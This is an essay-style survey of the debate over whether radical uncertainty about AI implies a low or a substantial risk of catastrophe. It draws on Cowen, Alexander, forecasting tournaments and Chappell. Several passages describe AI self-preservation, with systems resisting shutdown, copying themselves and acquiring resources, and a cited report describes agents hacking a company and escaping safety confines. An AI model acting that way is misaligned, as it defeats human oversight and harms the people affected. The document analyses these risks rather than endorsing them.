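# Does radical uncertainty about AI justify a low or a substantial estimate of catastrophe?

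## The dispute and the terms it needs

Nobody can foresee the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the debate over radical uncertainty concerns what this implies about the risk of catastrophe. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, that no one can predict where such a large technological change leads, so forecasts of human extinction deserve little weight. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, that not knowing how something will go is no reason to expect it to go well. He put his own estimate of extinction from AI at 33%.

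A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3 should regard odds of 7 to 3 against rain as a fair bet. A prior is the credence a person holds before taking particular evidence into account, such as the evening's clouds. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a comparably severe, lasting loss caused by AI. In ordinary speech, the word also covers a war or pandemic that kills millions. Forecasters have defined it in several ways, and the choice of definition can change an estimate severalfold.

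### Measurable risk and radical uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases in which anyone can work out a probability, either from the make-up of the situation (a fair die) or from a long record of similar cases (house fires). He used "uncertainty" for cases in which neither is available. An insurer cannot tell whether a particular house will burn down this year, but it can set a premium from the records of many similar houses. A woman thinking of opening a kind of restaurant her town has never had has no such records. She can estimate her chances, but a bank manager with the same facts could give a very different number without making an arithmetical mistake. Knight thought that business profit was largely a reward for bearing this kind of uncertainty, because nobody can insure against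 it.

The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the distinction in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They call uncertainty resolvable if someone can look up the answer or describe the outcomes with a known probability distribution, as in roulette, and radical if neither is possible. People facing radical uncertainty often cannot say what the possible outcomes are, so they cannot assign probabilities to them. Kay and King think that using numbers in such cases gives a false air of precision. They advise decision-makers to work out what is going on and to prefer plans that would hold up under many different futures.

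An old objection to this comes from the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, who built the theory of personal probability. In their view, a person's choices among bets reveal a credence whether or not she can defend it, so the restaurant owner has one too. Both camps can accept a definition of radical uncertainty as a state in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes and no agreed method gives their probabilities. Without an agreed method, an individual can still have a credence, but two careful people may have very different ones and no procedure for settling which is right.

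Most people in the dispute accept that the long-run effects of AI count as uncertainty in Knight's sense, or come close to it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a die to separate ignorance from randomness. One face certainly has a star, and three others might. A person might answer one in six when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, and four in six when asked whether a star could come up. The roll is random, but the gap between the answers comes from not knowing what is on the faces. According to CSET, ignorance is the dominant form of uncertainty about AI risk. Some writers infer that a range of probabilities should replace the single number, a proposal known as imprecise probability.

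### Probability, firmness and action

People in this debate often conflate three questions: what probability of catastrophe to hold, how firmly to hold it, and what to do. Cowen's post addresses all three. He calls every specific scenario unlikely, which is a claim about probability. He also recommends "radical agnosticism", which is closer to a view about how little we can rely on anyone's probability. And he concludes that society should go ahead with AI, which requires further premises about the downsides of holding back.

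Firmness means how far new evidence would move a credence. Take two coins. For the first there is a record of 10,000 tosses, half of them heads. The second has an unknown bias, and nobody has ever tossed it. A sensible person gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss of either coin. Now each coin lands heads ten times in a row. If she began by treating every possible bias as equally likely (a disputable choice, but a common one), then Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

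(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

For the untested coin that is 11/12, or about 92%. For the coin with the long record it is 5,011/10,012, or 50.05%. Her starting estimate was the same for both coins, and the difference in the evidence behind it showed only when new evidence arrived.

Two people may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, even though one has a settled view of the technology and the other has almost no view and would move to 1% or 30% after a single surprising result. When optimists and pessimists call an estimate uncertain, they may be describing how easily it would change rather than how high it is.

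Decisions about precautions depend on what is at stake and what the precautions cost, as well as on one's credence in catastrophe. A person with a low credence can consistently favour expensive safety measures, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. A person with a high credence can oppose a particular measure because she thinks it would not work.

### What "low" and "substantial" have meant in numbers

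The best-known attempt to collect such credences is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction, mainly on short-term political and economic questions. Over four stages, they revised their forecasts and reasoning with teammates, and they could win prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until then, so for the distant questions FRI rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

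According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or cut the population below 5,000, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The figures rose to 2.13% and 12% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, which is much milder than catastrophe in the sense used here.

Although low, the superforecasters' 0.38% was about five times their own figure for extinction through nuclear weapons (0.074%) and nearly ninety times their figure for natural causes (0.0043%). It was low partly because they doubted that the technology would arrive in time. Among those who answered a survey after the tournament, the median rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely or to transform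 the world as deeply, would exist by 2070. Among the AI experts who answered, it rose from 2% to 6%. Despite their low estimate, the superforecasters, like the experts, gave AI the largest share when participants divided an imaginary $10,000, or the working time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers.

It is hard to say how much weight the medians deserve. The forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower numbers, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. These figures seem to favor a low estimate, but the expert median comes from five people, and Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025),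 the journal version of the results, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tried to find out why. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to say more than 10%. They recruited the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and through a wider search among AI safety and generalist researchers. Because participants were selected for their differing views, the gap between the groups does not show how opinion is divided in general. Participants estimated the probability of "existential catastrophe", defined as extinction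 or a collapse in which annual world output stays under $1 trillion, or the population under a million, for at least a million years.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, after video calls, online debate and a median of 80 hours' work by the sceptics and 31 by the concerned, the median forecasts were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to policymakers' response to AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well. Final forecasts also varied widely within each group, from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned. The most worried sceptic was therefore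 closer to the least worried concerned participant than to the sceptics' median.

The sceptics mainly argued that extinction by 2100 would require many separate things to go wrong in a short time. They also thought that killing every human being is very hard, that people would probably learn to control the systems, and that arguments about AI wanting to harm humans were mostly theoretical. The concerned group thought that progress was fast, that commercial pressure was strong, and that nobody yet knew how to give an AI the goals its makers intend. They also expected "instrumental convergence", in which a capable system seeks resources and tries to avoid being switched off because both usually help it achieve its goal, whatever that is, and this brings it into conflict with people.

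One concerned participant attributed much of the gap between the two sides' estimates to how they set up the calculation. The sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps required for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiply those of the steps required for it to survive. With four steps at an even chance each (an invented figure), the first method gives about a 6% chance of extinction and the second about a 6% chance of survival, so the result depends almost entirely on which outcome each side starts from. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but not on whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill off a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years or that the species would go on living beside something cleverer than itself.

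The sceptics and the concerned participants were closer on many other questions. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant work (the median sceptic gave 90%, the median concerned participant 88%). When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, which included a halving of the population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned 40%. Much of the dispute over 2100 is therefore about how soon harm would come.

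Rosenberg and colleagues also collected evidence on what is here called firmness. They asked participants how their forecasts would change if METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group concluded by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic would move from 0.1% to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Without such a finding, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to about 23%. Neither group, then, expected to change its mind much by the end of 2030.

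There are fairly tight limits on how unsure a person can consistently be about a very low estimate of catastrophe. Her present credence must equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. As Rosenberg and colleagues observe, someone at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes 0.1% to the average. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that next year's evidence will raise her credence to 10%, it should be at least 2% today.

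Even some sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ if the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% rather than 25%.

These figures are all dated. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the later study ended in May 2023. Some of the short-range forecasts have already proved wrong. The tournament's superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and its experts expected this in 2030, but Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score in July 2025. Both forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by more, though this bears on the pace of AI and only indirectly on its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According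 to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's eighth round of questions covered the arrival of AGI, AI's overall impact on human society and near-term progress on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete.

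## The case that radical uncertainty is a reason for calm

Tyler Cowen bases his case for calm on failures of foresight much larger than the superforecasters' ten-year error about the mathematics medal. He opened his 2023 post on Marginal Revolution by telling American readers that they had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country dominated much of the world and no new technology radically changed life. He wrote that AI would end this technological stability and that American dominance was already under strain. Because hardly anyone is prepared for such upheaval, Cowen regards almost every reaction to AI, hopeful or despairing, as a way of coping. His argument is then roughly as follows.

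1. Nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, and it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao.
2. No one is good at predicting the medium- or long-term results of a technology this radical, and that includes the people who build AI and the people who fear it.
3. All specific scenarios for AI are therefore "pretty unlikely". Extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone might imagine.
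4. Destroying is easier than creating. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate finds it harder and harder to see how everything hangs together, while "boom" remains easy to say. The longer she talks, the more pessimistic she becomes.
5. The right response to predictions of doom is "radical agnosticism". Arguing back on the pessimists' own terms only feeds the illusion that anyone can predict the outcome.
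6. The old stability is ending whatever people do about AI, so they should ask what they will get in return for the upheaval. AI offers immense benefits, including help with other threats to human survival. Society should "take the plunge".

Cowen still supports work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. But his hopes for it are modest. In a talk quoted by New Savanna (2023), he said that nobody seriously expects to succeed in 97% of cases, and that even then the 3% of AIs that turned out badly could reproduce and take over.

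### What Hayek and Popper contribute

Cowen writes that at some point a person's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to pull her away from worries about extinction. He does not explain the remark, but each name stands for a serious argument.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge an economy runs on is spread among millions of people, and no single mind holds it all. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing what caused the shortage. Nobody could have listed their adjustments in advance. Similarly, someone thinking about AI can picture an attack or an accident, but not the thousands of responses by engineers, firms, courts and users that might contain it. Failing to foresee how society would cope is therefore weak evidence that it would not.

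Karl Popper argued on logical grounds in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and nobody can predict scientifically what people will know in future, because anyone who could would know it already. The argument fits AI rather well, since AI's effects depend on discoveries that nobody has made, including how to control it.

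Both men thought some social prediction was possible. Hayek thought people could foresee general patterns in a complex system, though not particular events. Popper allowed conditional predictions, such as that capping rents will lead to a shortage of flats. "If developers give a very capable system the wrong goal, it will resist being switched off" is also conditional. It may be false, but Popper's argument does not show that it is, and finding out requires the kind of detailed argument that Cowen declines to have.

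Popper's advice on policy also fits poorly with Cowen's argument. He favoured piecemeal reform, in which people make small changes, watch the results and reverse any mistakes. That supports adopting a new tool gradually. It gives less support to a plunge, and none to a step that nobody could reverse if it failed.

### How agnostic the argument is about probability

Cowen makes claims about probability, about what to do, and about how people reason. A reader can accept any one of these without the others.

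As a claim about probability, the argument depends on inferring "each scenario is unlikely" from "nobody can predict this". Even if that inference is right, extinction could come about in many ways, and a later section discusses how likely an outcome is when many unlikely scenarios lead to it. The argument may also be inconsistent with Cowen's own predictions that AI will overturn most people's "apple carts" and do considerably more good than bad. The philosopher Justin Weinberg, in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, pointed out that the prediction of upheaval is itself bold, and that lacking certainty does not make speculation pointless.

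Weinberg suggested that technology is easier to foresee than social change. In 1950 *Popular Mechanics* described life in 2000 and anticipated, in some form, video calls and the spread of plastics, but it expected "the housewife of 2000" to do the cleaning. A reader objected that the article also had her hosing down waterproof furniture and melting plastic dishes in hot water. Weinberg conceded that he might have been too generous to the article, which would be more reason for humility. The record of past forecasts supports Cowen on the need for humility.

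His own recent forecasts do not look very agnostic. He told a New York audience in May 2026 that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", as Fortune (2026) reported. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the summary of a keynote in which he expected "human bottlenecks" to hold annual growth to about 2.5%, up from 2%. On a February 2026 podcast, The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he said that AI would not make the world very different in five years but would in ten to fifteen. He argued that government, universities and other institutions that are hard to change quickly make up almost half the American economy and will slow the change. He also doubted that AI would ever rapidly improve itself without human steering. He did not think that the theories that AI will kill everyone or put everyone out of work were close to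 being true.

Cowen could defend his view with Hayek's distinction between general patterns and particular events. Large institutions generally change slowly, and a person can rely on that pattern without claiming to foresee particular events. But people who worry about AI also appeal to general patterns, such as the tendency of capable systems to seek resources whatever their goals. The two sides then have to argue about which patterns will hold, and the unpredictability of history no longer favours either.

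Cowen is much less sure about how well society will adapt. He told The Long Game that Americans must rebuild their world, as they did after the Revolution, and that it is "highly uncertain" how well they will do it. In a review of Robert Wright's book on AI, reprinted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on Robert Wright’s The God Test* (2026), he was "somewhat worried" that a coming change in what people hold in awe would not go well. By 2026, then, he was more agnostic about institutions than about extinction, which he was fairly confident would not happen.

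### The challenge to bet on disaster

Cowen also questions whether the pessimists fully believe their own forecasts. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he answers the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a small chance that it kills everyone, and therefore thinks it pointless to bet against the stock market. Cowen tells such people to keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out of the money" puts, contracts that pay out if prices fall far below their present level. He thinks most bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the holder could collect before everyone died. Few of the worried buy these puts, and he suggests that deep down they sense that "it really won’t be that bad after all".

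In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replied that the investment advice he hears from people worried about AI safety is mostly to buy. They believe AI will transform the economy and that this carries some chance of extinction, but the transformation matters more to an investor. Some recommend contracts that pay out if the market rises sharply.

This explains why the pessimists own shares, but Cowen has already allowed for that. Whether they should also buy puts depends on how disaster would arrive. Suppose a woman estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe and thinks share prices would collapse first in a third of those cases (both figures are invented). There would then be only about a 3% chance that her puts paid out before a catastrophe, and the money would be useful only for whatever time was left. She might reasonably keep her $5,000 without doubting the 10%.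 Cowen's test works best against someone who expects a slow and visible disaster. To apply it more widely, he has to predict that disasters of this type would usually be slow and visible, though he said no one could foresee the course of events. Even if he showed that the pessimists were insincere, that would be rather little evidence about AI.

### Whether long speculation drifts toward doom

The claim about bias could be true even if Cowen is wrong about probability. People tend to judge an event more likely after imagining it in detail. A community that spends years describing ways for AI to kill everyone will have many vivid accounts of disaster and few equally vivid accounts of ordinary institutions coping. Its members may then mistake a large number of stories for strong evidence. Cowen makes a related point when he jokes about a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories",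 since each part of such an argument can sound plausible while the whole remains doubtful.

The best available test gives his prediction little support. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues organised eight weeks of debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics' forecasts stayed almost unchanged, and the concerned group became somewhat less pessimistic. The participants had already thought about AI risk and were hearing arguments from both sides, so newcomers who talk mainly to one another might still drift towards pessimism. But the result is evidence against a general rule that longer discussion produces more pessimism. Pessimists may also dominate long discussions simply because people who find the arguments weak stop talking about them.

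There may be a bias the other way. Cowen says that most people are psychologically unable to imagine living through radical change. If so, they could easily underrate disasters unlike anything they have known. His premise that destroying is easier than creating also applies to the real world as well as to what people imagine. If a few people or machines can wreck what millions of people built, that is a reason for some concern, regardless of how easy the destruction is to describe.

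Anyone who accepts that the bias exists still has to decide how far to correct for it. The bias might justify cutting an estimate of 30% to 20%, or to 2%, and Cowen gives no way to choose between the two.

### A defence from Hume

Some of Cowen's defenders start from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher and historian. Hume held that nobody can discover what a cause will do by examining the idea of it. People know that fire burns because they have seen it burn. Nobody has seen a machine far cleverer than humans, so, they argue, nobody can establish by reasoning alone that such a machine would wipe out humanity. Hume also warned against reasoning through long chains of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets them. In his *History of England* he traced events to many circumstances that the people involved could hardly have grasped. His modern followers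 conclude that estimates of AI risk should carry wide margins of error, and that researchers should spend more effort observing how real systems behave.

This version improves on Cowen's by making clear what should change a sceptic's mind. We now have some of the relevant experience. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company and hijacked a public website showed that current systems can break out of their safety confines. A follower of Hume has to count such incidents as evidence that containment can fail, though hacking a company is far less serious than causing human extinction.

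If Hume's principle means that nobody can deduce that a superhuman machine would be deadly, it also means that nobody can deduce that it would be harmless. Hume's method also assumes that people will survive to learn from their mistakes. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build a better one, but nobody could study human extinction afterwards. Much therefore depends on whether smaller failures would come first and be similar enough to a catastrophe for people to learn from them.

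### The plane and the end of stasis

Cowen anticipates the objection that no one would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land safely. He replies that we can't stay on the ground. The era of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so "ongoing stasis" is not an option. If people do nothing, he argues, they will still face upheaval and may gain nothing from it.

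The risk of going ahead with AI does have to be compared with the risks of a world without it, including wars and pandemics that AI might help to prevent. But that comparison needs probabilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe from other causes is 2% this century, and that advanced AI would halve it. Building AI would then lower the total risk to about 1.5% if AI adds a 0.5% risk of its own, but raise it to about 11% if AI adds 10%. Someone who is truly agnostic about AI's own risk can't say which of these cases is true, so agnosticism alone doesn't justify going ahead.

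The end of stasis also does not settle how fast to go or what precautions to take. When The Free Press reprinted Cowen (2023) that year, an editor introduced it as an argument that AI "cannot and will not be stopped". Even if that is right, AI may still arrive sooner or later, with more testing or less. Cowen wrote in The Free Press in 2026 that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI, but he allowed that its exact speed would vary with economic and political circumstances. On The Long Game he said that he had favoured restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, would keep them if he were in charge, and would be "entirely happy" if they had gained a few years. So he accepts that governments can affect the pace of AI, at least in a rival country, though he expects the gains to shrink.

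His 2023 argument against waiting relied heavily on that rivalry. He wrote that a delay might produce "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem". In the podcast he was still extremely uncomfortable about a Chinese lead, but he also doubted that America could do much with an advantage of two or three years before China caught up. If a lead of that length is of so little use, giving up some of it for better safeguards is a smaller sacrifice than the post implied.

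In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked companies to slow the improvement of their models without stopping it, and to use the time to strengthen safeguards and allow independent oversight, according to Mint's *Viral*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes three stages: independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among developers in America and other democracies, and then some international agreement that includes China. Amodei's later proposals for legislation include a speed limit intended to prevent fully "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Whether or not these plans are wise, they are alternatives to both halting AI development and rushing ahead with it.

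Cowen might reply that such plans are useless without cooperation between states. In 2023 he thought no international option was available, since governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. That judgement now looks too sweeping. By the autumn of 2026 some developers had paused parts of their own work, and the American and Chinese governments had held talks about AI. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal, and OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators too. In July a newsletter writer who favours rapid progress, and who had long doubted that government would do much to delay it, thought a slowdown might be coming (Faster, Please!, *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*).

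Governments had also shown that they could intervene. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed the American action against that Anthropic model in June as proof that a pause is possible, although he thought the government had acted clumsily and for bad motives. Another speaker in the same conversation said that such unstructured regulation looked selective. But blocking one company's model is far easier than slowing AI development everywhere.

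None of this is an agreement between states to slow down. The companies chose their own pauses and can end them. Homeland Security News Wire notes that commercial rivals rarely hold back for long, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and according to Alberto, Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The plan includes strict limits on AI chip exports, so China had reason to see it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Cowen himself now expects the two countries to cooperate at times, but mainly against terrorist groups and troublesome smaller powers, much as America worked with the Soviet Union in the Second World War.

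## The case that ignorance leaves the risk substantial

People who reject Cowen's conclusion make claims of different strengths. Some hold only that unpredictability is no reason to feel safe. Others add that it leaves perhaps a 1% chance of disaster, which they consider enough to act on. A smaller group expects disaster from a superhuman machine as long as nobody knows how to control one. These claims need very different support, though it is easy to slide from the mildest to the most alarming.

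### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander's reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten defends the mildest claim, that uncertainty about AI is no reason to assume it will be safe. In his summary, Cowen argues that nobody has any idea how AI will go and that it will therefore be fine. Alexander called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He thought people had made the same mistake for years about when very capable AI would arrive. They had no idea, so they assumed it was decades away, and from 2017 onwards progress was faster than most of them had expected.

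He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could say what would happen next. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy some uranium, or they might all have died long ago. Few people would conclude that the ship was harmless and stop thinking about it.

The example shows that ignorance is no reason to expect safety, though it is less clear that ignorance is a reason to expect danger. People would worry about the ship because they know a few things about it: somebody built it, the builders could cross interstellar space, and it is coming here. If the astronomers had found only a faint smudge they could not explain, they would know even less, and almost nobody would worry. Whether AI is more like the ship or the smudge depends on what people do know about AI.

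Alexander also complains about Cowen's phrase "distant possibility". He asks whether it means 33%, which is his own estimate, 5 to 10%, which he took to be the median AI researcher's, or 1%. He suspects that the phrase lets Cowen avoid dismissing extinction while still telling people not to worry, without checking whether any one number would justify both. The complaint is a good one, because "distant" could describe either a one-in-a-million chance of fire this year, which a homeowner can ignore, or a 5% chance, which she would be foolish to ignore. Alexander does not claim to derive his 33% from ignorance. He says that forming a belief takes work and that he has thought about this one a lot, although he also says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for 50%, a rule with problems of its own. His estimate gives humanity about a two-in-three chance of surviving, and he insists that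 Cowen's argument would still have been a bad one if it did.

Zvi Mowshowitz answered the same post almost line by line. He wrote that nobody should pretend a 50% risk is undefined and therefore almost zero. He said he would refuse to board a plane if he were only 90% confident that it could land, and if someone told him that everybody would have to fly eventually, he would start work on aircraft safety.

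Mowshowitz also asked what Cowen counts as a specific scenario. Nobody watching early humans master fire could have foreseen steelworks, but an observer might have guessed that humans would spread, bend nature to their purposes and crowd out other animals. A guess that broad isn't improbable merely because it lacks details. He thinks it is just as broad to predict that machines smarter and faster than people, and able to copy themselves, will end up in control. The fire example relies on hindsight, however, since we already know which broad prediction came true. Mowshowitz also goes further than Alexander. He thinks most outcomes would be terrible once AI passes a certain level of ability, and that view needs evidence about AI.

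The charge of fallacy is unfair to Cowen as a summary of his whole post. He never wrote that all would be well, and he expected a large absolute amount of harm alongside the larger good. His case for going ahead also relies on the end of American stasis, on China and on the benefits of AI, which Alexander's two steps leave out.

The charge is much fairer on probability. When Cowen calls extinction distant "just like every other future", he may mean that each detailed story of extinction is unlikely. This is equally true of each detailed story of human flourishing, and it doesn't tell us how likely extinction is across all the ways it could happen. He may instead mean that extinction of any kind is unlikely, but that doesn't follow from unpredictability. Alexander considered three other reasons to think it unlikely and rejected them all: the historical record, the sheer number of other outcomes,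 and the lack of proof. A defender of Cowen can still argue for any of the three, and needs to argue for at least one, because agnosticism cannot justify Cowen's later confidence that AI will not kill everyone.

### A small chance that is large enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tried to state the least that someone has to accept in order to take the danger seriously. His premises are roughly these:

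1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, sooner or later. Nothing in principle prevents it, and nobody should count on politics or society to block it. We can't be confident that it is more than ten years away, and a reasonable person gives at least a 1% chance to its arriving within five.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
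3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people might credibly lose control of their affairs bit by bit.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or of losing control. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive counts as credible.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, and leaves open what form these should take.

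The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, and the chance of catastrophe is smaller. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe over the period would be 0.1%. Chappell's argument is meant to work even at that level. He counts a risk as "substantial" if it is large enough to deserve attention, even if most people would call it tiny.

His reasons for refusing to go much lower are in an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*. There are several ways to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe this century. A person might reason from the fact that humanity has never yet wiped itself out. She might start from the silence of the galaxy, which could mean that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves before they spread. She might defer to specialists, or judge the arguments about each danger for herself. Chappell does not know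 which approach is best, so he spreads his credence over all of them. The result is an average in which each method's estimate counts in proportion to how far he trusts the method:

credence = (trust in method 1 × its estimate) + (trust in method 2 × its estimate) + ...

Suppose someone puts 80% of her trust in a method that gives a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, 15% in one that gives 1% and 5% in one that gives 10% (invented figures). Her overall estimate is then 0.008% + 0.15% + 0.5%, or about 0.66%, and about three quarters of it comes from a method she thinks is probably wrong. To get below 0.1%, she would have to put less than 1% of her trust in the method that gives 10%, which Chappell thinks would be overconfident.

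Chappell considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable and leans towards 1%. These figures cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, so AI's share is lower. He admits that they are "basically made-up numbers" which he could not robustly defend. A reader pointed out that people tend either to exaggerate probabilities of this size or to ignore them, which might tempt campaigners to push their guesses up a little. Chappell argues, however, that a much lower number requires great confidence in one method, and that even a low number can matter. He puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at any given nuclear reactor during his lifetime below one in a thousand, but still wants the reactor to have safety engineers.

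Alexander had defended a similar view years earlier on his previous blog, Slate Star Codex, against a reader who thought human-level AI almost impossible. He wrote that being that sure means claiming you could make a million such predictions in a notoriously difficult field and get only about one wrong. Such confidence is sometimes justified. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can be nearly certain of losing because she knows roughly how many tickets there are, but nobody has a similar basis for calculating the odds of human-level AI.

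#### The objection that the 1% has no support

The main opponent in the comments on Chappell's post was fergusq, a self-described AI researcher. Fergusq argued that a reasonable prior puts the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade far below 1%. There is hardly any evidence to overcome that prior, on this view, because current language models lack abilities that a general intelligence would need, such as noticing what they cannot do and efficiently learning it. Most of the ideas behind recent progress are old, and rapid progress early in a field's life is a poor guide to how far it still has to go. Ada Lovelace was already warning in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another hundred years.

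Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when AI is surprising almost everyone and a fair number of specialists take the prospect seriously than in a decade picked at random. He thought Lovelace's contemporaries should also have raised their estimates, while remaining 99% confident that they would soon hit an obstacle. Another participant, David Mathers, reasoned that if the chance of human-level AI within a hundred years is 25%, spreading it evenly gives 2.5% per decade. Cutting the next decade's share to a fifth of that, to be cautious, still leaves 0.5%. He added that 25% might be far too high, since forecasting a century ahead is extremely hard.

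The objection is right that "We can't be sure it won't happen" is not evidence for 1%, because people can say the same of cold fusion or any other invention. Yarrow Bouchard asked whether everyone should also give Hinduism, which has 1.2 billion followers and very high stakes, more than a 1% chance of being true. Mathers answered that advanced AI, unlike the supernatural, conflicts with no known law of nature, and that several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. This is a sensible answer, but it appeals to evidence, and an estimate of 1% relies less on ignorance as it relies more on investment, expert opinion and the speed of progress.

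The sceptical prior also has a weakness. If superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually and every decade is equally likely, a 1% chance per decade means it could take up to a thousand years. "Far less than 1%" requires many thousands of years, or a good chance that nobody ever succeeds, and fergusq offered no argument for either. Another commenter guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million, and knew of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggested otherwise. But the lack of a model doesn't support one in ten million any more than it supports 1%. An AI also won the mathematics medal years before forecasters expected, which is a reason to distrust very confident claims that a given advance is far away. Chappell has the stronger case on the narrow question of whether near-term superintelligence deserves at least a 1% chance. His second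 premise, that humanity might not survive it, received much less scrutiny.

fergusq had a separate reply that grants the 1%. Companies and governments already take AI risk seriously, so it is not neglected, and nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist. That is an objection to spending more on the problem and leaves the probability where it was.

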